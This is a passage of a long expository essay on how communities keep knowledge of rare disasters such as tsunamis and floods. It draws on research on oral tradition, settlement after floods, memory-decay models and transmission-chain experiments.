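# How myth, ritual and tradition preserve knowledge over centuries and millennia

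## Knowledge that may go unused for a lifetime

If a strong earthquake shakes a coast and the sea then draws back far beyond its usual low tide, a tsunami may arrive within minutes and people should go to high ground at once. The National Weather Service's *Tsunami Safety Rules* (2025) lists both signs, along with a loud roar from the sea. On most coasts, however, damaging tsunamis are so rare that nobody alive has seen one, and anyone who recognises the signs must have learned them from other people. Societies have kept such knowledge in stories, songs, rituals, religious rules, crafts and monuments, in some cases for centuries and perhaps much longer. Anthropologists, historians, psychologists and geologists have studied how they do this and how it fails.

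On 26 December 2004 the warning signs of a tsunami appeared in Aceh, at the northern end of the Indonesian island of Sumatra. *Surviving a Tsunami* (Yulianto, Kusmayanto and colleagues, 2009) collects eyewitness accounts of that morning. The earthquake damaged buildings and knocked people off their feet, and when it stopped many of them went outdoors to look at the damage. At Lambaro Beach, outside the city of Banda Aceh, Rizal Seurapong and a friend watched the sea recede by what he reckoned was four kilometres and saw fish flopping on the seabed. He did not think of a tsunami, and the wave caught him as he tried to flee. The sea began to flood the mainland 15 to 20 minutes after the earthquake. An estimated 160,000 people died in Aceh.

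Seurapong lacked a piece of long-horizon knowledge, which is a warning or practice whose benefit comes so rarely or so late that one person's experience seldom confirms it. One kind is warnings about rare events, such as tsunamis or great famines, which go unused for decades or centuries and then matter enormously for a few minutes or months. The other kind is everyday practices whose benefit is delayed or invisible. A cook may soak a root for days to remove a poison that does its damage over years, so nobody falls ill that night if the cook skips a day. Such practices are often causally opaque, meaning that their users do not know why they work or explain it wrongly.

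Warnings tend to fade because nobody needs to use them. A daily practice gets plenty of use, but people are always tempted to shorten it because they see the effort it takes without seeing the benefit.

### Why experience cannot keep a warning alive

If an event has the same chance *p* of happening each year, the chance of going *n* years without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to two cases, counting a generation as 25 years.

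| Chance each year | Average gap | Chance of 50 years without the event | Chance of 80 years without the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years (4 generations) | about 60% | about 45% |
| 0.2% | 500 years (20 generations) | about 90% | about 85% |

If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, about 60% of people live through 50 adult years without experiencing it. If the chance is 0.2%, about 90% do. The problem is worse than these figures suggest for tsunamis, because a tsunami strikes a whole coast at once. If one adult in a village has never seen one, neighbours of the same age usually haven't either, so they can't pass on the experience. At 0.2% a year, there is an 85% chance at any given moment that the last tsunami was more than 80 years ago, in which case hardly anyone alive can describe it from memory.

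The rarer case is close to the real one for Aceh. Rubin, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *Highly variable recurrence of tsunamis*, dug trenches in a coastal cave 35 kilometres south of Banda Aceh, where successive waves had left beds of sand. They counted at least 11 tsunamis between 7,400 and 2,900 years ago, on average about 450 years apart. Later waves probably scoured away the more recent layers. The yearly chance was far from constant. One gap lasted more than 2,000 years, or over 80 generations, and then four tsunamis came within about a century. People could have learned about tsunamis from experience during that century, but not during the long gap before it. For the Thai coast, *High-frequency Coastal Overwash Deposits from Phra Thong Island, Thailand* (Gouramanis, Switzer and colleagues, 2017) gives an interval of 550 to 700 years. By the formula above, more than 90% of adults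 there would go 50 years without a tsunami.

A disaster on this scale also removes the people who could have told others about it. A large tsunami probably struck northern Aceh around 1394, some 24 generations before 2004. In *Archaeological evidence that a late 14th-century tsunami devastated the coast*, Daly, Sieh and colleagues (2019) dated broken trade pottery along 40 kilometres of shore. They found 3,871 pieces from before 1400 and only 70 from the following half-century, 56 of them from a single settlement on a headland above the reach of the waves. People resettled the low ground slowly over the next two centuries. According to the paper, the communities there had no historical precedent to alert them by 2004. Written records mentioned smaller tsunamis in Aceh in 1797, 1861 and 1907, but Yulianto and colleagues note that few people paid attention to those records.

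People can even learn the wrong lesson from experience. Most strong earthquakes bring no tsunami, so a person who runs uphill after each one will nearly always find that it was unnecessary. Tsunamis can also follow weak shaking, as they did on the south coast of Java in 1994 and 2006, when people on the nearest shores barely felt the earthquakes.

### Content, belief and the ability to act

A warning can save people only if its content survives along with the belief that it should be followed and the ability to act on it. *Natural Warning Signs of Tsunamis* (Gregg, Houghton and colleagues, 2006) reports a survey of 663 people in Thailand after the 2004 tsunami, which suggests how each of these can be missing. Before the first wave reached land, 69% had seen something unusual about the ocean, mostly a receding shoreline. Most did not evacuate. Only 24% had felt the earthquake, which was weak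 there, and residents attributed the shaking to wind, a passing truck or a neighbour rocking the house. When the sea withdrew, many walked out to explore the exposed seabed. The interviewers could reach only survivors, so the survey may well understate how many people failed to recognise the danger.

Friends and relatives who already knew of the disaster telephoned other people in Thailand to warn them. Many of the calls came too late, and some prompted the person who answered to go to the beach to see the big wave. Tilly Smith, a ten-year-old English girl on holiday in Phuket, warned people more successfully. She recognised the look of the sea from a film of the 1946 tsunami in Hawaii, which she knew from a geography class. She told her parents, and an unknown number of people nearby left the beach because adults were willing to believe a child.

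People who recognize the warning also need a safe place within reach. Most of the people Gregg and colleagues interviewed had to run for their lives and could not identify a safe place. Videos and witnesses suggest that the sea visibly withdrew at least three and a half minutes before the first wave came ashore. On a wide, flat coast, that may be too little time even for someone who knows what is coming. The Moken, an indigenous people of the Andaman Sea, had learned from their elders what a receding sea means, and they reached higher ground in time. On the Indonesian island of Simeulue, where a traditional warning saved thousands of people, the hills were close to the shore.

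A village can lose its belief in the story and its ability to act on it separately. It may keep telling the story as entertainment after it has stopped taking it as advice, or it may still believe the story but build over the path to the hill. Everyday practices depend almost entirely on belief, because daily use maintains the ability to perform them, but users have no way to check that they do any good.

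### How knowledge passes from person to person

Cultural transmission is the passing of knowledge or behaviour between people by teaching, imitation or telling. A cultural parent is anyone from whom a learner acquires a piece of knowledge, whether or not the two are related. *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents* (Tamariz, Walker and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual division of transmission into three routes, which goes back to Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman. In vertical transmission, children learn from their parents, which tends to keep a culture stable. In horizontal transmission, peers learn from each other. In oblique transmission, the young learn from older people other than their parents. A tradition tends to last when a community of elders all teach a child the same thing, but the culture can change quickly when one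 teacher or celebrity influences many learners, because the next such figure may teach something else.

The same researchers surveyed 1,905 Australian students and 4,000 of their parents, grandparents and friends. Family members resembled each other most in religiosity, political orientation, environmentalism and health behaviour, and less in music, reading and media use. This is modest evidence about transmission, because genes and shared surroundings can also produce resemblance, and the students came from a single university. Still, it fits the idea that a practice attached to religion is more likely to stay in a family than one attached to entertainment.

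Societies also differ a good deal in who teaches whom. *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution*, a review of the field, describes a 1986 study in which Barry Hewlett and Cavalli-Sforza estimated that parent-to-child transmission was extremely important among the Aka, a people of the Central African Republic. But *Where innovations flourish* reports that among Hadza and BaYaka children, about 75% of the teaching researchers observed went from child to child. Children can teach each other to climb or fish because they do these things every day. A warning about an event that last happened before their parents were born has to come from someone older, so children who learn mostly from each other may have fewer chances to hear it.

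Causally opaque knowledge seems to need more deliberate teaching. Bira, Hewlett and Hagen (2026), in *Teaching and the acquisition of complex and opaque cultural skills and knowledge*, followed children aged 3 to 18 in two societies of southern Ethiopia, the Koygu and the Nyangatom, for two hours each. The share of opaque knowledge was about 15 percentage points higher in what children learned through teaching than in what they learned in other ways. This figure should be read cautiously, because the researchers sorted skills partly by whether a child could pick them up through simple observation, which builds some of the result into the categories. Much of the knowledge they counted as opaque was also social, such as marriage norms and kin terms, although the list included medicinal plants.

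A transmission chain is a sequence of people in which each learns from the one before, and fidelity is the probability that one act of transmission passes an item on correctly. A warning that parents teach their children must be passed on about 18 times to last 450 years, or about nine times if grandparents teach their grandchildren directly. Societies can also protect a warning through redundancy, carrying the same content by several routes or in several forms so that one failure does not destroy it.

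### Living memory and what lies beyond it

In an influential 1988 essay, published in English as *Collective Memory and Cultural Identity* (Assmann and Czaplicka, 1995), the German Egyptologist Jan Assmann distinguished communicative memory from cultural memory. Communicative memory is what people share in ordinary talk. It has no specialists and no fixed form, and it reaches back about 80 years, or 100 at most, which is roughly as long as people can still learn about an event from witnesses or from those who heard them. Cultural memory preserves fixed points in the past through texts, rites, monuments and institutions, and it depends on people with a special duty to look after it. The distinction does not depend on writing, so a recitation that priests have learned by heart belongs to cultural memory even if nobody has ever written it down.

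Assmann's later restatement, *Communicative and Cultural Memory* (2013), gives an example from Assyria. King Esarhaddon made his vassals travel to Nineveh to swear loyalty. He did not trust ordinary talk to remind them of the oath once they were home, so he required them to perform a yearly ritual with water from a special jar.

Assmann also draws on the historian Jan Vansina, who noticed that people in African societies know a great deal about the last three generations and about the origin of the world and of their own group. They know almost nothing about the time in between, or hesitantly offer one or two names. Vansina called this the "floating gap" because it moves forward as the generations pass. If a tsunami returns about every 450 years, the last one will usually fall within the gap. People therefore have perhaps three generations to turn the memory into a song, a rite or a monument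 before those who could explain it are gone.

In cultural memory, a group keeps the parts of the past that it regards as its own and that define its identity, and people in each era rework them to suit their present concerns. A rule about running uphill has little to do with a group's identity. It may therefore last better as part of something that does, such as a story about ancestors or a god, though the reworking could then alter the practical detail.

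Scholars have long disputed whether oral tradition, meaning verbal material passed on by word of mouth beyond the generation that first produced it, can preserve facts over such long periods. In 1915 the American anthropologist Robert Lowie denied it "any historical value whatsoever under any conditions whatsoever", objecting to John Swanton and Roland Dixon's use of American Indian migration legends to reconstruct the movements of peoples. *The Debate over the Trustworthiness of Oral Traditional History*, an essay by the folklorist Richard Dorson, describes the exchange. Lowie pointed out that the Lemhi Shoshoni did not remember the visit of the explorers Lewis and Clark. He also argued that a legend which named the right direction of a migration proved little, since a guess would be right one time in four. Swanton answered that other evidence confirmed nine out of ten of the traditions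 he could check.

Vansina gave historians a way to work between these positions. Newbury (2007), in *Contradictions at the Heart of the Canon*, credits him with forcing the profession, from around 1960, to accept that oral sources can be critically examined in the same way as written ones. Vansina's later book, *Oral Tradition as History* (1985), first covers how a tradition arises and becomes a text to which the rules of textual criticism apply, then turns to its social setting, cultural conventions and how memory works. Among the method's critics, David Henige showed that traditions researchers had thought purely oral had often absorbed material from writing.

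Lowie's examples are weaker evidence against traditions that serve as warnings than against those that serve as chronicles. People can still learn from a story to go uphill in a flood after the date, the names of the dead and the cause of the water have been forgotten. But the missing date is the main difficulty for anyone who wants to know how long a tradition has lasted. Some researchers have since claimed that certain traditions preserve memories more than 7,000 years old. Such a claim depends on whether geologists can date the event independently, and on whether the tellers could have learned of it another way or guessed it.

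## How quickly communities forget rare disasters

People can keep talking about a disaster for about 80 years, but they may stop acting on it much sooner. Witnesses themselves usually forget quickly at first and then more slowly. *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?* (Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka, 2019) summarises the few psychological studies that followed memories for years. Students' knowledge of a course declined rapidly three to seven years after they took it, although some of it lasted 16 years. People's memories of the attacks of 11 September 2001 became inconsistent within a year, but they forgot little more over the next nine. Strong emotion can fix a memory for life, which should help people who have lived through a flood, but their children hear about it without having felt the fear.

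Those studies tested what individuals remembered. Fanta and colleagues studied how long whole communities keep acting on a memory by looking at where people founded new towns and villages after great floods.

### Czech settlements after seven floods

The Vltava normally carries about 145 cubic metres of water a second through Prague. Fanta and colleagues chose seven extreme floods there, in 1118, 1342, 1432, 1501, 1655, 1784 and 1845. Six count as larger than a 100-year flood, which has a 1% chance of happening in any year. The researchers added the 1501 flood because of its estimated flow.

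For each flood, the researchers collected the settlements founded in the 25 years before it and in the two 25-year generations after it, 1,293 places in all. They measured how high each settlement's historic centre stood above the normal level of the nearest watercourse. The Vltava basin was the test region and the rest of the Czech Republic was the control. They also placed virtual settlements at random on land that was still unoccupied, 99 times for each period, and measured those in the same way to find out how strongly water attracted settlers.

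Real settlements nearly always stood lower than the virtual ones, so people clearly wanted to be near water. In the generation after a flood, they founded new settlements higher up than in the generation before it. In the second generation, the heights fell back to about their earlier level. A curve that rises and then falls fitted the heights better than a straight line (p = 0.015). The heights showed no further trend in the third and fourth generations, but these are a poor test because some of them had a great flood of their own. For example, the third generation after 1784 lived through the flood of 1845.

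Fanta and colleagues conclude that flood memory depends on living witnesses and fades within two generations. They call the handing down of knowledge about distant events a myth. The timing doesn't quite fit the claim about witnesses, because building moved back towards the water while some of them were still alive. Someone who was ten years old during a flood would have been between 35 and 60 in the second generation. Perhaps the flood lost its influence when the people who had lived through it as adults no longer decided where to build.

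### Had the founders forgotten?

The study measured where people built, which may understate what they knew. A village needs water every day, while a great flood comes once in several generations. Fanta and colleagues accept that founders may have remembered the danger and judged the water worth the risk. A constant preference for water would explain why real villages stood lower than random points, but it doesn't easily explain why they moved up and then down again, because a 100-year flood is as likely in the second generation as in the first. Something must have changed in between. People may have given the danger less weight, or they may have used up the best higher sites.

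The control region is a more serious problem. New settlements moved uphill there too, and much further than near the Vltava. Fanta and colleagues reply that many of the seven floods struck all of Central Europe, including much of the control region. That is plausible, but it means they had no unflooded region for comparison. Any other countrywide change that affected where people founded villages could have produced the same pattern.

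Settlements founded near the Vltava after floods stood higher and higher over the centuries, especially from 1501 onwards. If communities had forgotten everything within two generations, the cycle should have restarted from the same height after each flood. The researchers suggest that some memory may have passed down, but also that later founders were moving into hilly country, where a village can stand well above its stream without anyone having thought about floods. The trend rests on only seven floods and was the only significant one of the four they tested (p = 0.041), so it is weak evidence either way.

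Population growth also makes it harder to tell whether people built in flood zones because they had forgotten past floods. Fanta and colleagues checked whether 252 settlements in valleys with mapped flood zones were inside the area that a 100-year flood would cover. They found no clear overall difference between the generations before and after a flood. But among settlements founded in the generation before each flood, the share inside the zones rose over the centuries, most visibly during a building boom after 1655. The researchers attribute this partly to a shortage of safe land. Between the 17th and 19th centuries, roughly 10 to 15% of new settlements were in flood zones even after major floods.

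They also think that people probably knew they should build higher but did not know where the flood zone ended. If so, these communities remembered to be cautious but lost the detail that would have made the caution useful. Some Japanese tsunami stones preserve that detail by marking the height the water reached.

Most of the settlements date from the 17th to 19th centuries, so the result depends heavily on the last few floods in one country. It is decent evidence that a great flood stops influencing where people build after about a generation, but much weaker evidence about what they knew about past floods. Chronicles, water marks on public buildings and religious traditions may have preserved some memory of them, and Fanta and colleagues left those sources for others to study.

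### Modelling how memory rises and decays

Hydrologists have put the same cycle of alarm and forgetting into equations. Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2015), in *Debates—Perspectives on socio-hydrology*, model a community on a floodplain whose memory of flooding changes as follows:

dM/dt = Δ(t) · F · D₋ − μM

- M is the community's memory of flooding, and dM/dt is the rate at which it changes over time t, in years.
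- F is the relative damage from a flood, from 0 (none) to 1 (total).
- D₋ is the population density on the floodplain just before the flood, where 1 means fully occupied.
- Δ(t) is zero except at the instant of a flood, when it adds the whole amount F · D₋ to memory at once.
- μ is the memory loss rate, which they set at 0.06 a year in their main example.

Between floods only the last term remains, so memory shrinks as M₀e^(−0.06t), where M₀ is its level immediately after the flood, and halves about every 11.5 years. If a flood does relative damage of 0.5 on a floodplain that is 80% occupied, and nobody there remembers an earlier flood, memory rises from 0 to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. People resettle less when they remember more, and with the settings in the paper the population density moves towards 1/(1 + 5M).

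| Years since the flood | Memory M | Density the floodplain moves towards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 33% |
| 25 | 0.09 | 69% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 91% |
| 100 | 0.001 | over 99% |

After 50 years the community is on course to occupy more of the floodplain than it did before the flood. The table illustrates the mechanism and does not estimate how long real towns remember. The modellers also tried loss rates from 0.015 a year, which would halve memory in about 46 years, to 0.24 a year, which would halve it in about three. The equation does not include generations or witnesses, so it cannot explain why a change would come after 25 years in particular.

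In a flood model by Viglione, Di Baldassarre and colleagues (2014), towns grew most reliably when their memory was neither very short nor very long. The model, described in *Insights from socio-hydrology modelling on dealing with flood risk*, uses a similar equation that counts time in average intervals between floods. At a loss rate of 1, a community keeps 37% of its awareness over one average interval, and at 0.1 it keeps 90%. The researchers varied memory, willingness to take risks and trust in levees (banks built to hold back a river), and ran 1,000 random flood sequences for each combination. Communities that forgot quickly and took risks settled close to the river, and floods ruined them. Communities that hardly forgot and avoided risk moved so far away that they lost the river's economic benefits, and they shrank too.

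In some cases the timing of the floods decided whether a town grew or declined. If a long quiet period came while a town was still small, people stopped being wary and settled too near the river, and the town declined. Another town with the same settings grew because its floods were more evenly spaced.

Too much memory does harm in Viglione and colleagues' model because of how they set up the economy. Growth slows with distance from the river and turns negative beyond a certain point, and people who remember floods settle farther away. This is a fair description of a flood memory that keeps people off good land for generations, but it fits a tsunami warning less well. A rule to run uphill when the sea draws back requires almost no effort until that happens, so a coastal village could keep it for centuries without becoming poorer. False alarms after strong earthquakes would add somewhat to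 the burden.

Levees can make communities forget the danger of floods sooner because they stop the small floods that would remind them. Di Baldassarre and colleagues compared a simulated society that only moved out of the way of floods with one that also built levees. The society without levees flooded often and lost between 5 and 25% each time. The one with levees had no flood damage from 1955 to 2045, forgot the danger and built heavily on the floodplain, then lost about 70% when water overtopped the levees in 2048. The researchers see the same effect in New Orleans, where levees replaced frequent small floods with rare catastrophic ones. Conversely, when the river Meuse flooded in 1995, it did much less damage than a flood of about the same size two years earlier.

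Both groups of modellers say their work is meant to explore how floods and societies affect each other, not to make predictions. Di Baldassarre and colleagues also concede that a society's real memory of floods is more complicated than their equation, because the media and political campaigners can raise or lower attention to the risk between floods.

### Talk fades faster than records

A single rate of forgetting may be too simple. The Universal Decay Model divides attention to something from the past into a part that comes from conversation, u, and a part that comes from records, v:

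du/dt = −(p + r)u

dv/dt = ru − qv

Here p is the rate at which conversation fades, r is the rate at which it turns into records, and q is the rate at which attention to the records fades. Conversation fades much faster than attention to the records, so total attention, u + v, drops steeply at first and then declines slowly.

The model was fitted to citations of 485,105 physics papers and about 1.7 million US patents, and to present-day online attention to songs, films and athletes' biographies of different ages. It generally described the decline in attention better than earlier curves with a single component. Records overtook conversation as the main source of attention after about 5 to 10 years for songs, films and papers, and after 15 to 30 years for biographies.

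These figures measure attention to old songs and papers, so they should not be read as the lifespan of a flood warning, which works only if people obey it. New songs and papers also compete with old ones every week, which is not how a village forgets its last flood. The data come from societies with plenty of writing and recordings, so they cannot show how long an unwritten tradition lasts. The two components were inferred from the shape of the curves, not from observed conversations.

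The time scale also depends heavily on what researchers count. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) applies a similar two-part model to mentions of people after their deaths, and finds that the conversational part fell below the lasting part after 14 days in the news and 18 days on Twitter.

Memory of hazards may follow the same general pattern, a quick loss followed by a much slower one. Song's *Improving Representation of Collective Memory in Socio-hydrological Models* tested this with a survey of 683 people on the Ningxia floodplain in China. The two-part curve explained 97% of the variation in flood memory, compared with 91% for simple exponential decay. Among city residents, the figures were 95% and 59%. Using the two-part curve in a flood model lowered the predicted losses from the same series of floods by 16%. The better fit supports the idea that some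 memory outlasts everyday conversation, though a curve with two decay rates is also more flexible and so can fit data more easily.

Even if records preserve the memory of a disaster, people may not act on it. Fanta and colleagues argue that once a flood is remembered only in chronicles and documents, it no longer affects what ordinary people do.

### House prices and web searches

House prices can also show whether people act on what they remember. *Floods do not sink prices, historical memory does* (Bellaver, Costantini and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 550,000 Italian home purchases between 2016 and 2024. In May 2023, a major flood in Emilia-Romagna displaced 45,000 people. Afterwards, the prices of nearby at-risk homes that had not flooded did not fall. In New York after Hurricane Sandy, by contrast, undamaged homes in flood zones sold for up to 8% less than homes in safer areas.

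Repeated floods did seem to affect house prices. Across Italy, homes at risk of flooding sold for about 1% less than comparable homes elsewhere, but the discount reached 2.5% in Liguria, 3.5% in Emilia-Romagna and 4% in Tuscany, which are among the most frequently flooded regions. Only buyers aged 36 or older got a discount, and it grew with the frequency of floods in their region. Bellaver and colleagues conclude that people learn more from a series of floods over a lifetime than from any single one.

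This agrees with Fanta and colleagues' view that information fades unless something repeats it about once a generation. But bargaining power may account for part of the difference, because the young buyers in the data had modest incomes and government-backed mortgages, and richer buyers of any age were more likely to get a discount. Prices in Emilia-Romagna may also have stayed level after 2023 because buyers there were already allowing for floods.

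Reminders can revive attention without a new disaster in the same place. Saito, Takano and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Dynamics of Collective Disaster Event Cognition in the Digital Sphere*, tracked Google searches for Japan's 2011 earthquake and tsunami up to 2025. Searches rose every March, when the country remembers the dead, especially at the fifth and tenth anniversaries. They also rose after earthquakes elsewhere in Japan in 2016 and 2024. Searches were lower farther from the damaged coast. The disaster is still well within living memory, so it is too early to know whether anniversaries will have this effect when no witnesses are left.

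## Copying from person to person, and why several teachers matter

Once the last witnesses of a disaster have died, people can learn about it only from someone who heard about it from someone else. Frederic Bartlett's *Remembering* (1932) describes the classic experiments on what happens to a story as it passes from person to person. Bartlett, a psychologist at Cambridge, gave one person a story to read and then asked them to write it down from memory. A second person read that version and did the same, a third read the second person's version, and so on.

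Bartlett's best-known text was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story of about 330 words. Two young men go to a river to hunt seals, and one of them joins a war party in canoes. During the fighting his companions say he is wounded, but he feels no pain and decides they must be ghosts. He goes home and tells his story. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies. Bartlett's English readers shortened the story, lost the names and made unfamiliar things familiar, for example by turning canoes into boats. By the end of one chain of ten people, the ghosts had disappeared and the man died of a battle wound.

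People did not pass on familiar material much more accurately. Bartlett gave a newspaper report of a cricket match to people who followed the game closely. He expected them to pass it on accurately, but they made almost every possible error. He wrote that the stories generally ended up "shorn of their individualizing features". A warning needs such individual details, including the path to the hill and the time left before the wave.

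Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* (2002) that Bartlett's experiments do not show that memory is always unreliable, although psychologists often cite them as if they did. Bartlett chose folk stories partly because they came from a society very different from his readers' own, and he expected them to change. He also thought that the experimental conditions strongly encouraged people to shorten things, and that writing a story out alone is very different from telling it to listeners. But he suspected that volunteers in an experiment take more care than people do in daily life. In an earlier book he had written that stories often change very little within a single group, even in their wording.

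So the experiments are better evidence about stories that pass to outsiders than about stories that stay within a community. But if a community's way of life has changed, its members may be much like outsiders to their own old stories. For example, people who no longer fish may not know what an unusually low tide looks like.

### A single line of teachers

If each person learns an item from one teacher, and each act of teaching succeeds with probability *p*, the item survives *n* generations with probability *p*ⁿ.

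| Fidelity | After 10 generations (250 years) | After 18 generations (450 years) | After 300 generations (7,500 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 15% | practically zero |
| 0.99 | 90% | 83% | 5% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 98% | 74% |

The 18 generations correspond to the average gap between tsunamis near Banda Aceh. A single line of teachers needs a fidelity of about 0.96 to have an even chance of lasting that long. For the same chance of lasting 300 generations, it needs a fidelity of nearly 0.998, or one failure in more than 400 acts of teaching.

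Real fidelity seems to be much lower. Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010), in *One cultural parent makes no culture*, judge from earlier studies that a fidelity of even 0.9 is rare in humans. Even birdsong, which is among the most accurately copied animal behaviours, has an error rate of 15 to 25% per generation, although young birds hear several tutors many times.

Some copying errors are too small for anyone to notice. In *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (2024), Derex, Edmiston and colleagues describe an experiment in which each person in a chain resized a picture of a handaxe to match the previous person's version as exactly as they could. People cannot see a difference in size of less than about 3%, so the sizes in different chains drifted apart. When people made clay figurines instead, the errors were about 8% for experts and 15%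 for everyone else.

### Learning from more than one person

A learner who misses something from one teacher may pick it up from another. Enquist and colleagues calculated how much this helps. Let *x* be the share of people who hold an item, and let each learner consult *k* people at random.

- The chance of learning the item from any one of them is *px*, because that person must know it (*x*) and the teaching must succeed (*p*).
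- The chance of failing with all *k* of them is (1 − *px*)ᵏ.
- The share who hold the item in the next generation is therefore 1 − (1 − *px*)ᵏ.

When very few people hold the item, this last expression is close to *kpx*. Each generation then has about *kp* times as many holders as the one before, so the item can persist only if *kp* is greater than 1. If it is, the share settles at the value of *x* that stays the same from one generation to the next. For *p* = 0.9 and *k* = 2, solving *x* = 1 − (1 − 0.9*x*)² gives *x* = 0.8/0.81, or about 99%.

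| Fidelity *p* | People consulted *k* | *kp* | Share after 10 generations, if everyone knew it at the start | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 35% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 99% | 99% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 5% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 | 47% | 44% |

Knowledge can survive poor teaching if each person learns from enough teachers. If everyone consults ten people, a fidelity of 0.23 is enough to keep an item known to 90% of the population.

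Extra lessons from the same teacher preserve knowledge much less well than lessons from different teachers. If each lesson has a 90% chance of passing on an item the teacher knows, two lessons raise that chance to 99%, but neither helps if the teacher doesn't know the item. With one teacher per learner, the share of people who know the item therefore falls by 1% every generation, leaving only 5% after 300 generations. With one lesson from each of two teachers, the share stays at 99% indefinitely.

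Enquist and colleagues also considered whether knowledge passed down through single teachers could survive if people rediscovered what their teachers failed to pass on. With one teacher and a fidelity of 0.9, an item stays known to 90% of the population only if 47% of those who missed it work it out for themselves, and by then teaching is hardly needed. Almost nobody can work out a tsunami warning alone, so rediscovery can't preserve long-horizon knowledge.

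The item might also keep the people who know it alive longer than others, giving them more time to teach it. At a fidelity of 0.9, it would have to lengthen that time by more than 11% to persist at all, and by 111% to stay known to 90% of the population. A warning has no such effect in a generation without a disaster. When a disaster comes, people who knew the warning may make up a larger share of the survivors, which could make it common again at once, but only if somebody still knows it by then.

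If learners could find people who know the item without any effort, it would never die out, because every learner would have a teacher who knew it. This is one reason to appoint a keeper whom everyone can identify. Choosing a teacher who seems successful is a poor substitute. With ten lessons and a fidelity of 0.5, people who know the item would have to be more than 512 times as likely to succeed as other people before it made sense for a learner to spend every lesson with one successful person.

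Some traditions seem to be exceptions, such as crafts that fathers teach only to their sons. Enquist and colleagues reply that researchers have seldom checked whether the father is the only teacher. In one study of the Maya, 64% of sons learned to hunt from their fathers, 13% from other relatives and 23% from people outside the family. Enquist and colleagues also accept that a long apprenticeship may make copying almost perfect.

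### What the model assumes

The result is about as simple as a model of culture can be, and several of its assumptions are doubtful for warnings.

It assumes a large population. In a small one, every item eventually disappears by chance, though Enquist and colleagues found that this quickly becomes rare as numbers grow. Near the threshold, a slight rise in fidelity could turn a short-lived item into one that lasted almost indefinitely. (A related model by Joseph Henrich, which Wilks et al. (2022) summarise, has small populations losing complex skills.)

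It also assumes that people never lose interest in what they have learned. *Repeated learning makes cultural evolution unique*, by Strimling, Enquist and Kimmo Eriksson, points out that people can abandon cultural information and pick it up again later, so an item must stay with people as well as spread. If only a share *s* of those who learn an item still care enough to teach it, the condition for survival becomes *skp* > 1. With two teachers and a fidelity of 0.9, an item dies out if half the learners drop it, since 0.5 × 2 × 0.9 = 0.9. The assumption of lasting interest seems to me the most worrying one for a warning, which a learner may never need.

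In the model, an item is either present or absent, so one correct telling is enough. With stories, a failed transmission often leaves a wrong version behind, and a learner who hears two versions may not know which to believe. Suppose learners consult three people and accept a version only if at least two of them agree on it, and that wrong versions never match each other. The share of the next generation with the correct version is then 3(*px*)² − 2(*px*)³, and the item can survive only if fidelity is at least 8/9, or about 0.89, whereas any fidelity above 1/3 is enough when learners need only one correct telling. Communities can reduce this problem by giving certain people the authority to correct a teller, as some Aboriginal Australian groups do.

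Finally, the model assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one teacher's failure doesn't change the chance of another's. Under this assumption, two teachers who each succeed 90% of the time both fail only 1% of the time. But if the second fails in half of the cases where the first fails, both fail 5% of the time, and if they always fail together, the second teacher adds nothing. Neighbours who all learned a story from the same grandmother tend to have the same gaps in it.

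Eriksson and Coultas, in *The advantage of multiple cultural parents in the cultural transmission of stories* (2012), tested the idea on people and dealt with this problem. In some of their chains, each person received the same story twice from one cultural parent and passed it on twice to one learner. In the others, each person received two possibly different versions, one from each of two cultural parents, and passed the story on to two learners. Everyone therefore received the story twice, and only the number of sources varied. They had first extended the mathematical model to allow errors in the two transmissions to depend on each other, and it still predicted that two parents would do better under plausible conditions.

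Chains with two parents kept more of the story than chains with one, both in a written experiment and in one by word of mouth. The errors in the two transmissions were not independent, and the first version a person received tended to get through more accurately than the second. This directly supports the claim that a second source helps even when errors are linked, but the evidence covers only stories and only the step from one parent to two. It does not show how many sources a real community would need.

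### Several layers in one lesson

Consulting several people is one form of redundancy. In *The Role of Redundant Information in Cultural Transmission and Cultural Stabilization* (2016), Acerbi and Tennie distinguish two meanings of the word. The first is copying the same thing repeatedly, from several people or from several demonstrations by one person. The second is taking in several layers of information during a single demonstration. Someone learning to tie a necktie can watch the hand movements, see what the cloth does, grasp what the teacher is trying to achieve and listen to an explanation. Each layer describes the same step, so one can make up for an error in another.

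Their simulation paired a learner with a perfect demonstrator who performed a sequence of 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. The learner had to get every step right, as in tying a knot, where one wrong step can ruin the result. If a learner copies each step correctly with probability *a* from each of *r* layers, the chance of getting all *n* steps right is [1 − (1 − *a*)ʳ]ⁿ. For 16 steps, four layers with an accuracy of 0.5 each give about a 36% chance of success, compared with about 19% for a single layer with an accuracy of 0.9.

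Four separate attempts with one layer each did far worse than four layers at once. At an accuracy of 0.5, the chance of getting 16 steps right in one attempt is about 1 in 65,000, and three more attempts barely change that. However, the learners in the main simulation remembered nothing between attempts. When Acerbi and Tennie gave them perfect memory, repeated attempts worked just as well as extra layers. They reasonably regard perfect memory as unrealistic, but a real apprentice remembers a good deal from one day to the next.

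Extra layers also take effort to use, so Acerbi and Tennie ran a further simulation in which the ability to use them could evolve in a population of 100. The ability evolved under four of the five assumptions they tried about this effort. In the case they examined most closely, complex behaviour was absent when each layer had an accuracy of 0.3 or less, because layers that are mostly noise are not worth combining, and it appeared abruptly at 0.4.

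Causally opaque practices give a learner fewer useful sources of information than tying a necktie does. A cook can show a child how to soak a poisonous root and say for how long, but the child cannot see the poison leave. Acerbi and Tennie note that when results are hard to observe, copying the actions themselves may be the only way to learn. A child who decides that one day of soaking looks as good as three cannot see the mistake by looking at the root.

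### Stories that last by changing

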